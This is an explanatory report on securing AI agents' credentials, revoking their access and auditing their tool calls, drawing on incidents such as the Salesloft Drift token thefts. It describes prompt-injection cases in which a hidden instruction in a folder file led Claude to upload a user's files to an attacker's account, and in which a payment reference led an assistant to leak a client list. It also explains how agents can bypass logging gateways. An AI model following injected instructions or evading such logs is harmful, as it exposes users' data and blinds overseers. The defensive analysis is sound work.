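| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The researchers chose these numbers by judgement rather than measuring them. The large reductions for theft and the small one for excessive permissions are plausible. The reduction of more than half for prompt injection looks generous, because the vault doesn't change what the model reads or which calls it issues. The researchers say the most valuable next step would be to measure this by running an established set of prompt injection attacks against an agent that uses the vault.

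### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how credentials were left unsecured in a working system. A healthcare technology company ran nine agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives an agent its own machine and access to a command line. Maiti is an executive at Commure and founded nFactor Technologies, so this too is an insider's account.

An audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One agent's shell file, which runs whenever a command line opens, contained 12 API keys, including keys for GitHub and the company's model provider. On two machines, every program could read the file that held all the agent's credentials. A third machine had another exposed key for the model provider. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

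The company fixed all four on the same day by deleting the keys from the shell files and restricting who could read the credential files. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't isolate the credentials, because an agent can still read a file that belongs to its own user account. Maiti doesn't report replacing the exposed keys, and the repair procedure saved backups of the shell files, which would still contain the old keys unless somebody cleaned them too. Several less serious findings about credentials in other files were still open.

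Maiti proposes a sidecar that holds every key, limits the rate and size of requests, and forwards them only to approved destinations. He writes that it eliminates this whole class of exposure. That follows from the design, but the study doesn't measure it. He calls the sidecar arrangement the company's "migration target", and the latest of the three machine set-ups he describes still kept credentials in files. The study reports results from 90 days of use, but its dated steps cover only about five weeks.

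The healthcare study is good evidence of the problem but weak evidence for the solution. Twelve keys ended up in one file without an attack, because people set up an agent in the ordinary way and added a key whenever it needed another service. OpenClaw now offers an alternative: the agent requests a credential, the user types it into a masked prompt, and the value goes directly into a store without entering the chat.

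### What an attacker can still do

A thief who has copied a token can use it from anywhere until it expires or somebody revokes it, and the thief's calls bypass the company's gateway. If the token stays in a vault, an attacker can use it only through the agent, and only while they control the agent. The gateway can check and record each call, which gives the company some chance of noticing the attack.

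But the proxy adds the token to any request for the right address, including one prompted by an injected instruction, so it prevents theft of the token but not misuse of the access. Docker's handling of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines and sign their work, has the same limit. The private key stays outside the sandbox, where programs inside can't copy it, but any of them can request a signature.

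The vault doesn't reduce a token's permissions either. hi120ki points out that if a Slack token can read channels and post messages, Anthropic's vault cannot limit it to reading. The company has to request narrower scopes when it obtains the token, or block the tool that posts. This is why Kenney and colleagues lowered their rating for excessive permissions by only a quarter.

An attacker can also supply their own credential. In one case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the uploads because they went to an Anthropic address that Cowork has to be able to reach. The user's own credentials remained safe. Anthropic fixed the problem by having a proxy reject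 any request to its API that doesn't carry the session's own token. A proxy may therefore need to check which credential a request contains as well as where it is going.

The standard components of Anthropic's products, such as the virtual machines, held up well, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. Anthropic draws this as another lesson for companies that want to build their own proxy.

### One store for every secret

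A vault also puts many credentials in one place, so a single break-in could expose everything a company's agents can reach. The company with 500 employees and eight MCP servers could have 4,000 employee tokens in its vaults. Before it used vaults, an attacker might have found 12 keys on one badly configured machine.

This has happened to at least one AI platform, although the extent of the damage is unclear. In 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to its customers' stored secrets and advised them to replace their keys. Kenney and colleagues, who cite the incident, note that it doesn't prove the intruder took or used every secret.

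A central store is probably still the better choice for most companies, because specialists can guard it and only one copy of each key has to be replaced. But that depends on who can use the store. An attacker doesn't need to break the encryption if they can get a session with somebody else's vault just by asking for one.

Anthropic's vaults belong to a workspace, a division of a company's account. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use any vault in it when starting a session. They could act with the secrets without being able to read them. Suppose a developer in marketing has an API key for a workspace shared with the finance team. He can start an agent with a finance employee's vault and have it search the accounts, and the accounting system will treat the request as hers. This is another confused deputy problem, and it bypasses the identity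 provider's rule that only finance staff may connect.

hi120ki's remedy is to give only administrators access to Anthropic's management console and API keys, and to build a separate page where employees log in and connect their own accounts. The company's application then selects the vault that belongs to whoever is asking. hi120ki has published software for this. Separate workspaces for finance and marketing would also reduce the exposure, though not within each department.

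AWS builds a similar restriction into the vault itself. AWS says that only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can use it. If that works as described, the marketing developer could not use the finance employee's access, because his session would belong to a different user.

Some programs have so much access that they become a central target even without a vault. Another AI agent carried out the healthcare company's audit and could log in to all nine machines to look for exposed keys. Maiti acknowledges that this access made the agent the most valuable target in the fleet. The company limited the agent's permissions and kept logs that the agent could not alter, but he suggests that an ordinary scanner might be a better choice because it has no model to mislead.

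Outsiders cannot easily judge how well suppliers protect their credential stores. Kenney and colleagues did not verify how Corvic encrypts stored tokens, separates its customers from one another or controls its own administrators' access. They used 16 probes to look for the credential in the agent's sandbox, but a breach of the vault could cause the largest loss.

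## How quickly and completely can access be taken away?

A company may need to cut off an agent because an employee leaves, a laptop goes missing or someone steals a supplier's tokens. How fast access ends depends on which part of that access the company revokes and whether the revocation reaches the systems that accept the agent's calls.

### What there is to revoke

The invoice assistant's access to the accounting records depends on the employee's user account, the application's connection to the accounting system and the tokens that connection uses. Revoking one can leave the others working.

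| What the company revokes | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's account | Her new logins, and new approvals from the identity provider | Tokens that other systems have already issued, API keys, and agents with their own identity |
| One agent | That agent's calls | Her other agents, and any credential the agent has copied |
| One connection | One application's access to one system | Other applications' access to the same system |
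| A refresh token | Renewals | The current access token, until it expires |
| An access token | Calls that present it | The refresh token, which can obtain another |
| One tool | Calls to it through the gateway | Other tools, and other routes to the same system |

A company can revoke a single agent's credential only if the agent has its own, as Claude Cowork does with its session token. Dodds (2026) points out in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place* that if two agents share a GitHub token, revoking it for one breaks the other, so people hesitate to revoke it during an incident. He was writing for Kody, whose product holds the keys and gives each agent a separate connection that can be closed, but avoiding shared keys is sound advice even without the product.

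Offboarding, the removal of a departing employee's access, is the most routine case. Suppose the finance employee connected two AI applications to the same eight MCP servers, making 16 connections. Three of the servers use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, and she approved the other five by hand. The identity provider therefore controls only the six connections to the first three servers. When an administrator disables her account there, those six can no longer renew their access.

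The other ten may keep working because their refresh tokens came from each tool's own authorization server, which may have no way to detect that she has left. Model Context Protocol notes that without the extension, offboarding requires revoking access in each service separately. Her Monday summary could therefore keep running after she leaves, unless the AI application stops it. Somebody also has to replace any API key she could have copied.

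### Why a revoked token can still work

Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning that they include the user, the permitted scopes and the expiry time, and the authorization server signs them. An MCP server can check the signature with a published key, without contacting the authorization server. This makes each call faster, but it also means the MCP server accepts a revoked token until it expires.

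If an agent makes one call every two seconds and a revoked token keeps working until it expires, the agent can make another 1,800 calls (3,600 seconds ÷ 2) after a 60-minute token is revoked just after issue. With a 5-minute token, it can make 150. If revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half as many.

| Token lifetime | Most calls after revocation | Average |
|---|---|---|
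| 5 minutes | 150 | 75 |
| 60 minutes | 1,800 | 900 |
| 24 hours | 43,200 | 21,600 |

The rate is an assumption. An agent that waits for a model between calls may be slower, and a thief running a script may be much faster.

### What Enterprise-Managed Authorization does to tokens already issued

Under the draft standard by Parecki and colleagues that underlies Model Context Protocol's approach, once an administrator changes the policy, the identity provider can refuse the client's next request for an ID-JAG, the short-lived assertion that the client exchanges for an access token. But the draft has no step for cancelling an access token that the tool's authorization server has already issued, and it doesn't cite OAuth's standards for checking or revoking tokens. It therefore supports a narrower claim than Model Context Protocol's description of revocation at the identity provider as "taking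 effect immediately across all MCP clients".

The tool's authorization server sets how long the old token lasts. In the draft's example of an AI agent, the ID-JAG is valid for five minutes, but the access token is valid for 24 hours. If an administrator revoked that agent's access at five on Friday afternoon, the agent could still read data until about five on Saturday afternoon. A client that already has an unused ID-JAG could exchange it for an access token after the revocation, which would extend access by up to five minutes.

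The 24 hours are only an example. The sample code in *Identity assertion*, part of the Model Context Protocol's guide to its Python software kit, uses an access token that lasts 300 seconds. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* suggests a short lifetime "such as one hour" and says that Anthropic doesn't control it. A company should ask each tool's supplier how long its access tokens last, because it could be five minutes for one connector and a day for another.

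The design prevents indefinite access because the client must return to the identity provider once its access token and ID-JAG expire. If the tool's authorization server issued a refresh token, against the draft's advice, the client could keep renewing its access without the identity provider's approval.

Claude holds a refresh token from the identity provider, which Anthropic tells developers to treat as long-lived. This is less of a problem because the identity provider must check that the token is still valid and apply the company's policy before it issues another ID-JAG.

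### Ways to shorten the delay

The simplest remedy is a shorter token lifetime, but it means more renewals. In the company with 500 employees and eight MCP servers, 4,000 connections in constant use would need 4,000 renewals an hour with 60-minute tokens and 48,000 with 5-minute tokens. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, each renewal normally involves two requests, one to the identity provider and one to the tool's authorization server. If the identity provider fails, agents with 5-minute tokens lose access within minutes, while those with longer-lived tokens might keep working until it recovers.

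With token introspection, the MCP server checks with the authorization server that a token is still active before accepting it, so a revocation takes effect on the next call. This adds a request to every call, about 1,800 an hour for one busy agent, and the MCP server can't accept calls safely while the authorization server is down. Caching each result for, say, 30 seconds avoids most of these requests, but then up to 15 more calls could succeed after a revocation.

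The sample authorization server in the Python kit uses random strings as access tokens and keeps their details in its own store. The strings themselves contain none of these details, so deleting a token's entry from the store can end access at once, provided the MCP server checks the store on every call.

OAuth also defines a revocation endpoint, an address on the authorization server where applications can send requests to cancel tokens. The standard requires support for cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. An MCP server that checks only signatures will still accept an access token after the authorization server cancels it. The endpoint is meant for the application that received the token, so an administrator who no longer trusts that application has to use the tool's own settings instead.

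The last remedy is for providers to warn one another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines signed messages for events such as the end of a user's session. When the finance employee leaves, the identity provider could send one to the accounting system, which could then cancel her tokens before they expire. This avoids a check on every call, but both providers have to support CAEP and agree on how to identify her, and the accounting system has to act on the message. If the message arrives late or not at all, her old tokens keep working in the meantime.

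A gateway can refuse an agent's next call even if the agent's token is still valid, because all the agent's calls pass through it. This is probably the fastest way to cut off an agent inside the company, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token and calls the tool directly.

Parecki and colleagues allow for a defence against such copies, in which the client proves that it holds a private key and the authorization server then issues a token that works only with that key. A thief who takes only the token cannot use it. This does not help if the thief also takes the key, or if the company wants to stop the agent that holds it.

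### Following one revocation along the chain

An MCP server often holds its own token for the accounting system behind it, separate from the one the assistant presents.

Suppose the assistant receives a 60-minute token at 8:50, and at 9:00 an administrator removes the finance employee's permission at the identity provider:

1. **Identity provider.** It refuses any new ID-JAG from 9:00.
2. **MCP server.** It accepts the assistant's current token until 9:50, unless it checks with the authorization server or receives a warning.
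3. **Accounting system.** It continues to accept the MCP server's own token, possibly for months, because nobody has revoked that one.

After 9:50 the assistant can no longer use the third token through the server. But a background job the server has already started might still use it, and so might an attacker who breaks into the server. To remove the employee's access completely, the company has to revoke the server's token too, either in the accounting system or through the server's supplier.

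In an emergency, it makes sense to revoke the server's token in the accounting system first, because that blocks every call that depends on the token. If the server uses one token for the whole finance department, however, everyone in the department loses the tool. Separate tokens for each employee avoid this, but the company then has more tokens to track.

### When a company deletes a credential from a vault

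A vault holds another copy of the credential. Anthropic describes the credentials in its vaults as "re-resolved periodically", meaning its service looks them up again while an agent is running. Deleting or replacing a credential therefore affects running sessions without a restart. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation gives no interval for these lookups, so a company cannot calculate the longest delay as it can from a token's lifetime.

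The session continues. Anthropic tries to connect to the MCP server without a credential, and if the server requires one, the agent gets an error for that tool but can still use its others. If a session has several vaults, Anthropic uses the first one with a matching credential, so an administrator who deletes the employee's accounting token should check that no other vault in the session contains one.

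Deleting the vault's copy of the token stops the agent from using it, but doesn't stop somebody who has copied the token elsewhere. To stop them, the company has to revoke the token at the accounting system. Waiting for the token to expire may not help, because some credentials last almost indefinitely. The sample Slack credential in Anthropic's instructions expires in 2099, and a fixed API key may have no expiry date at all.

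Anthropic can notify the company's software when somebody deletes a credential or when a token fails to renew. If an employee disconnects the assistant in the accounting system's own settings, the company might learn of it only from the renewal notice, which comes when Anthropic next tries to renew the token. The company can also test a credential directly, and the result is "valid", "invalid", or "unknown" if a temporary fault prevented the check.

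Neither Anthropic's documentation nor the Model Context Protocol's gives a measurement of the whole delay, which would be more useful than these descriptions. Dodds writes that Kody rejects a revoked API token on the next request, but this is a vendor's description of its own tokens rather than a measurement, and it doesn't cover keys at the services behind Kody. An interest group at the Model Context Protocol is comparing the token lifetimes that companies use in production, which could at least show how long the delays can be.

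A company can measure the delay by having a test agent call a harmless tool every two seconds, revoking the agent's access and counting the calls that still succeed. It should test each connector and each kind of revocation separately, because deleting a vault credential may cut off access quickly even if disabling an employee account does not.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to take data from many of Drift's customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

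Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of the thefts. Salesloft's *Trust Center* adds how the intruder got in, and two customers, Cloudflare (2025) and Workday, describe their own cases. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account, and later takes customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud environment |
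| 8 August | Earliest known use of the tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | The intruder uses Drift's email tokens on a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The intruder exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Latest date that Google gives for the Salesforce thefts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
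| 23 August | Cloudflare and Workday learn of the problem |
| 28 August | Google reports that it has revoked the affected email tokens |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the mass revocation, and by then most or all of the Salesforce thefts were over. It is unclear how much of that time was spent noticing the problem and how much revoking the tokens, but the revocation was probably the quicker part. Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once, so it did not have to wait for hundreds of customers to act.

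That did not cover every connection. Some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys, and Salesloft told them to revoke those keys themselves in each product. Eight days after the Salesforce revocation, it emerged that the email tokens had also been stolen. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the incident had affected it, but it investigated and found one exposed email account. Its Salesforce data was untouched.

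Customers also lacked information in the first days. Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had revoked the connections, but gave few further details until Google published its findings on 26 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. When Salesloft cut the connection, Cloudflare had no indication that it was a victim. It found out three days later, and on 25 August it disabled the Drift user account and revoked the client ID and secrets on its own side.

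Cloudflare's timeline also shows the weakness of counting calls. The intruder first logged in on 12 August and spent several days studying how Cloudflare's Salesforce data was organised. On 17 August they started a single bulk export, which finished in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. A token that expired after 5 minutes would still have allowed the export. A limit on large exports might have helped more than a shorter-lived token.

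Short-lived access tokens would also have been a weak defence on their own, because the thief had refresh tokens and could probably have renewed access for as long as those worked. Larsen and colleagues do advise Salesforce customers to set shorter session timeouts, which limit how long a thief can use one session.

The tokens were in the supplier's systems, so the thief could get them without tricking a chatbot. Even careful limits on what a customer's chatbot could say would not have protected that customer. The same could happen to any AI supplier that holds tokens for its customers' mail or accounts.

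Cutting access so broadly also disrupted companies whose data was safe. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, although Salesloft reported no sign of malicious activity there. While the connection was down, that product could not update Salesforce records, and its tools for deals and forecasts were unavailable or out of date. Drift stayed offline until 16 September. A company that relies on an agent for daily work needs a way to do that work by hand, or its staff will have a strong reason to delay revoking the agent's access.

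### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation blocks future calls but doesn't bring back data that somebody has already read. The Salesforce thief searched the stolen text for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those keys. Cloudflare searched the text taken from its own support cases and found 104 of its API tokens, which customers may have pasted in when they asked for help. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them, but it could do this only because it could work out what the thief had taken.

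An intruder can also use access to create more access. The intruder in Salesloft's GitHub account added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs. Revoking the credential used to create a guest account doesn't necessarily remove the account, so the company has to look for such additions separately.

The invoice assistant has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because invoices it has already read remain in the model's context after the accounting system rejects its token. It can still answer questions about them or post them elsewhere. To prevent this, an administrator has to end the session, revoke the assistant's other connections and delete any saved history. If the assistant has already posted the client list in the contractors' channel, the administrator can delete the message, but the contractors may have copied the list.

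## What does a record of each tool call contain, and what can it show afterwards?

After a company revokes the invoice assistant's access, it still has to find out which invoices the assistant read, what it posted and who asked for the job. The main evidence is whatever the company's systems recorded at the time.

### A record of one invoice search

A useful record of the Monday search might look like this, with the question that each field answers:

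```
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T09:00:03Z",          ← When did it happen?
  "employee": "employee-2741",             ← For whom did the agent act?
  "agent": "finance-assistant/weekly",     ← Which agent made the call?
  "model": "example-model-2026-10-01",     ← Which version of the model wrote it?
  "tool": "accounts/search_invoices",      ← What did the agent try to do?
  "arguments": {                           ← With which values?
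    "status": "overdue",
    "entity": "uk"
  },
  "decision": "allow, rule 1, policy 12",  ← Was it permitted, and by which rule?
  "credential": "vault/accounts-2741",     ← Which access did it use?
  "result": "complete, 14 invoices",       ← What came back?
  "trace": "7c1e5a90b2d84f6691c03ad7e85f2b14"   ← Which other records belong with it?
}
```

The credential field names an entry in the vault and never contains the token, because anyone who can read the log could use a token they found there.

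The model version and the employee's ID are easy to leave out of the record. MCP requests have no field for the model, so the AI application has to record the version. If the assistant runs under its own identity, its token doesn't identify the employee, so the application has to supply the employee's ID too.

A log can include every tool call and still be of little use if it leaves out the details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper also shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires approval before the assistant emails a customer, but its log has no approval field, nobody can tell from the log whether the assistant obeyed the rule.

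The company should record refusals, retries and approvals too. In another example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or found a way around the block.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller record that includes the source and a hash of each piece of text the model read, the approval's ID and the number of times the call ran. An investigator could use those fields to trace a strange message back to the payment reference that prompted it.

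### Joining the records of four systems

No single system has all this information. The same search might leave these four entries:

```
AI application      09:00:02   model writes search_invoices for employee-2741
Gateway             09:00:03   rule 1 allows the call
MCP server          09:00:03   token valid, query sent to the accounts
Accounting system   09:00:05   account "mcp-server" reads 14 invoices
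```

The last entry doesn't identify the employee or the assistant, because the MCP server uses its own token to access the accounting system. An investigator could match the entries by time, but clocks differ slightly and several jobs may be reading invoices at nine on a Monday. Matching is much more reliable if all four entries contain the same trace identifier.

The usual way to pass one along is a field called "traceparent", from a web standard named Trace Context:

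```
00-7c1e5a90b2d84f6691c03ad7e85f2b14-5d02c9e17ab3f486-01
```

The first part is the format's version. The second identifies the whole job, the third identifies the step that made this request, and the last shows whether the sender is recording the trace. *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025) set out how to put this field in an MCP request, and the July 2026 revision adopted the convention. The field goes in the "_meta" part of the request, beside the protocol version.

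Kearns writes that this lets a company follow one operation from the AI application through the client and server to whatever the server calls. But MCP only specifies how to send the identifier and doesn't require anyone to do so. The identifier is also in the request body, so a gateway that reads only headers will miss it. Cole mentions a related proposal to copy such values into headers.

Every program that handles a request has to pass on the request's identifier. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log. The agents don't yet pass the trace context to one another, so following a request requires joining the logs of all the agents it reached.

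The records also need common field names, so that one search can find every team's calls. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, supplies them in its conventions for generative AI, which cover model calls, agents and MCP. Each agent run, model call or tool call becomes a "span", one timed step of a trace. The conventions for MCP are still experimental, according to OpenTelemetry's *MCP* and the monitoring company OpenObserve, and have recently moved to a separate repository. OpenObserve warns developers to record a tool's name as "gen_ai.tool.name" and not "mcp.tool.name", which the conventions don't define.

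Companies often use tracing to find slow or broken software, and may keep only a sample of traces for that purpose. A company that wants to use traces as an audit record has to keep all of them, or at least all that contain tool calls.

Even complete traces may not show which approval a call was made under. Suppose the finance employee has approved two jobs, the Monday summary and a one-off review of a customer. The summary fails and restarts, which splits its calls across two traces, and the review reads some of the same invoices. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that if no recorded field depends on which approval a call came under, the log is consistent with more than one way of matching calls to approvals. The general argument is sound, since an investigator cannot recover a fact that affected nothing in the log. The paper's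 worked example doesn't demonstrate it, however, because its two supposedly different readings divide the six calls in the same way.

Mishra and Sharad propose that a gateway attach an identifier for the approval to each call as it happens. If an agent starts another agent, the second agent's identifier points back to the first. OpenTelemetry can carry such an identifier but doesn't define one. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis, so they have an interest in the problem, but a company could add the identifier to its records without buying anything from Splunk.

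### MCP's Logging feature and the missing audit record

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has never had an audit trail, so the deprecation of its Logging feature in July 2026 did not remove one. Logging let a server send diagnostic messages to the client, each with a severity level such as "warning". The protocol lets clients keep these messages but doesn't require them to, and under the new revision a server must not send any unless the client enables them in its request. The protocol also prohibits personal identifying information in the messages, so a server could not have used them to name the employee behind a call.

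Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* deprecates the logging feature because mature logging tools already exist outside the protocol and the feature added work for every client and server while providing little value. The recommended replacement is OpenTelemetry or, for servers on the employee's own computer, the standard error stream, where programs usually write diagnostics. The feature still works, and the earliest date for its removal is 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging*.

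This leaves a company free to run MCP without keeping any record. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published by a privacy professionals' association in September 2026, Duraphe welcomes the protocol's new central control over access but criticises its lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. Duraphe thinks most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, and learn only during an incident that they can't. The criticism is fair about audit records but slightly too strong about tracing, because the July revision documents a convention for it.

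Metere agrees that MCP provides no standard record of decisions to admit a server, but considers this "out of its chosen scope" rather than a bug. Another layer can write the record without changing any MCP message, as his own company's product does. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *SMCP* and propose an extended protocol with built-in audit logging, identity checks and policy enforcement.

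Metere's argument about where to keep the log is stronger. A protocol can't record a shell command that bypasses it, or which rows the accounting database returned, so a company needs records from other layers whatever MCP requires. A short list of mandatory fields would still help, because a company that buys three MCP servers may get three different sets of fields, and may not discover that one omits the caller until it needs that information.

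### How a hash chain reveals changes

An employee who has misused the assistant, or an intruder who has taken it over, may want to alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable. The logging software computes a hash of each entry together with the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. The three calls from the Monday run would produce a chain like this one, with invented hashes of four characters in place of the usual 64:

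```
entry 1   search_invoices, overdue, allowed      H("GENESIS" ‖ entry 1) = 3fa1
entry 2   post_message, finance-team, allowed    H(3fa1 ‖ entry 2)      = 9c07
entry 3   post_message, contractors, refused     H(9c07 ‖ entry 3)      = d42e
```

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "GENESIS" as this value. The paper also includes a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

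Suppose somebody changes the channel in entry 2. The recomputed hash is now 51b8, which doesn't match the stored 9c07. If they replace the stored hash too, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on 9c07.

The attacker can get round this by recomputing every later hash, which takes a computer very little time and makes the altered chain consistent. They could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries still match each other. To detect either change, the company needs a copy of the latest hash, d42e, somewhere the attacker cannot reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests storage that prevents overwriting, or a public transparency log.

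The company has to decide how often to save the latest hash. If it saves the hash every hour, an attacker could rewrite up to an hour of records without detection. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, recommends saving it after every privileged action where the risk is high. An older method protects earlier entries by changing the secret key as the log grows. According to *VCT* (2026), Schneier and Kelsey combined such keys with a hash chain, so that an attacker who takes over the logging machine can't alter earlier entries unnoticed.

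These protections add little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a system that checks each call and writes a signed, chained record of it. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Yet only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records this way.

A valid chain doesn't prove the log is complete. If the assistant posts a message through a shell instead of the gateway, the gateway writes no entry and the chain still passes verification. The chain also can't correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

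*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that prevents some omissions by running an action only after its record is in the log. Actions that bypass the system still go unrecorded. The system has to log each result in a second entry, after the action runs. If that entry is missing, the action may have failed, or it may have succeeded just before the logging software crashed.

A better check for omissions is to compare logs that different systems write independently. If the messaging service recorded three posts by the assistant and the gateway recorded two, one post bypassed the gateway. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) suggests the same check for OpenClaw. A tool call in its runtime log but not its session transcript may mean that someone edited the transcript.

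### What suppliers give administrators

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all let enterprise administrators export some record of what employees do with the companies' AI assistants. The content and retention period vary by product and plan, and gaps in the records can be hard to identify from a feature list.

Anthropic has described such a gap in Claude Cowork. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches employees' computers for suspicious activity. The virtual machine that isolates Cowork's code also kept this software out, so the software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic learned of the problem when customers' security teams asked about it. It responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs through OpenTelemetry's export format, but concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring".

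Anthropic later moved MCP servers that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. A company that wants strong isolation should therefore also ask what its security staff could still observe.

In 2025, a fault allowed Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log.

OpenClaw, which a company runs on its own machines, keeps far more detail. Gruber and Hilgert found full conversations on the disk, with each tool call linked to its result. Deleting a session only renames its transcript. But OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, so investigators can compare the logs with the transcripts only if they start within a day or someone has copied the logs elsewhere. In a case like the Salesloft Drift thefts, the logs from the first theft would have been deleted more than a week before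 the mass revocation.

An administrator can test any of these products by having the assistant make a known call, then checking whether it appears in the export, how long it took to arrive, and which of the ten fields the record contains. The test should include a refused call and a call through a tool on the employee's own computer, since a product may record only some kinds of call.

### What an investigator can reconstruct

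Good records can usually connect an action to a request. Gruber and Hilgert could often follow OpenClaw's transcripts from the user's message through the model's reasoning to the tool call. Scheduled jobs leave separate records, which help distinguish what a user asked for that day from what the agent started on its own.

The records are much less useful for detecting manipulation. Suppose a payment reference contains an instruction to post the client list in the finance channel, and the assistant follows it. Rule 2 allows any post there, so the record correctly shows a valid token, a permitted tool, a permitted channel and a successful result. Anthropic says that in such a case the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call" and that there is nothing to find afterwards.

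A log that stores only "complete, 14 invoices" omits the payment reference. If the company also keeps the full results, an investigator searching for the source of the odd post may find the reference there. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends keeping the model's complete inputs. OpenClaw doesn't store the exact context it sends to the model, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from transcripts and memory files that may have changed since. Even if given the exact context again, the model might not make the same call.

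The model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it made a call. Gruber and Hilgert point out that OpenClaw can save only what the model's supplier returns. For current Claude and Gemini models, that is a summary of the reasoning. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but could not check them against what drove the model's choice. An explanation can omit the instruction that mattered or give a plausible reason that had no effect. Investigators should treat it as a lead and rely on the calls and results for proof.

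In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well records support conclusions about an agent's sources. They used 64 saved actions from a simulated bank, where agents had listed the inputs behind each action by labels such as "in-3". An investigator examining a transfer might want to know where the account number came from and which document the agent cited for it. Two AI models acted as the investigator.

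In 28 of the cases, the answer depended on a table that linked each label to a document. Without the table, the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 cases, and guessed the right source in 22 of them. With the table, it gave supported answers in 24 cases. The other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave 21 unsupported answers without the table and 21 supported answers with it.

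An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly, with or without the table. A company should therefore preserve the links between its records and use simple software to follow them, even if an AI model writes the final report. The study included no human investigators, so it doesn't show how well they would do. It also concerns the documents an agent cited, which may differ from the ones that influenced the agent.

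A log may not show where an attack entered the system. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, produced a report with false information. The agent's log was enough to rule out invention by the model and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned file in the knowledge base. But the log didn't record which function in the program had loaded the file. The code had 1,895 places where outside content might have entered, and only 377 of them could be ruled out from the log. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would take hours.

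Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that uses an application's source code and a few labels from the application's developers. After reading the log, an analyst can use it to search for the code behind a suspect step, such as loading a file from the knowledge base. In Cai and colleagues' own tests, Origin led to the right entry point in all eight incidents and reduced the amount of code to inspect by 64–94%, but eight is a small sample. Origin handles only applications whose code fixes the order of steps, so it would not work for the invoice assistant, which chooses its own steps. Logging the name of every file or record the agent loads is simpler, and might have resolved the GPT-Researcher case in minutes.

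### Volume and delay

Agents produce more records than people can read. If 500 employees each have an assistant that makes 200 tool calls a day, the company gets 100,000 records daily. At ten seconds each, reviewing them all would take about 278 hours. Reviewing a random 1% would take less than three hours but would have a 99% chance of missing any given harmful call.

The records are also large. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) notes that a model call produces far more data than an ordinary web request, much of it long, unstructured text. Greptime sells a database for such data, but the claim is hard to dispute because each request to a model can include the whole conversation so far.

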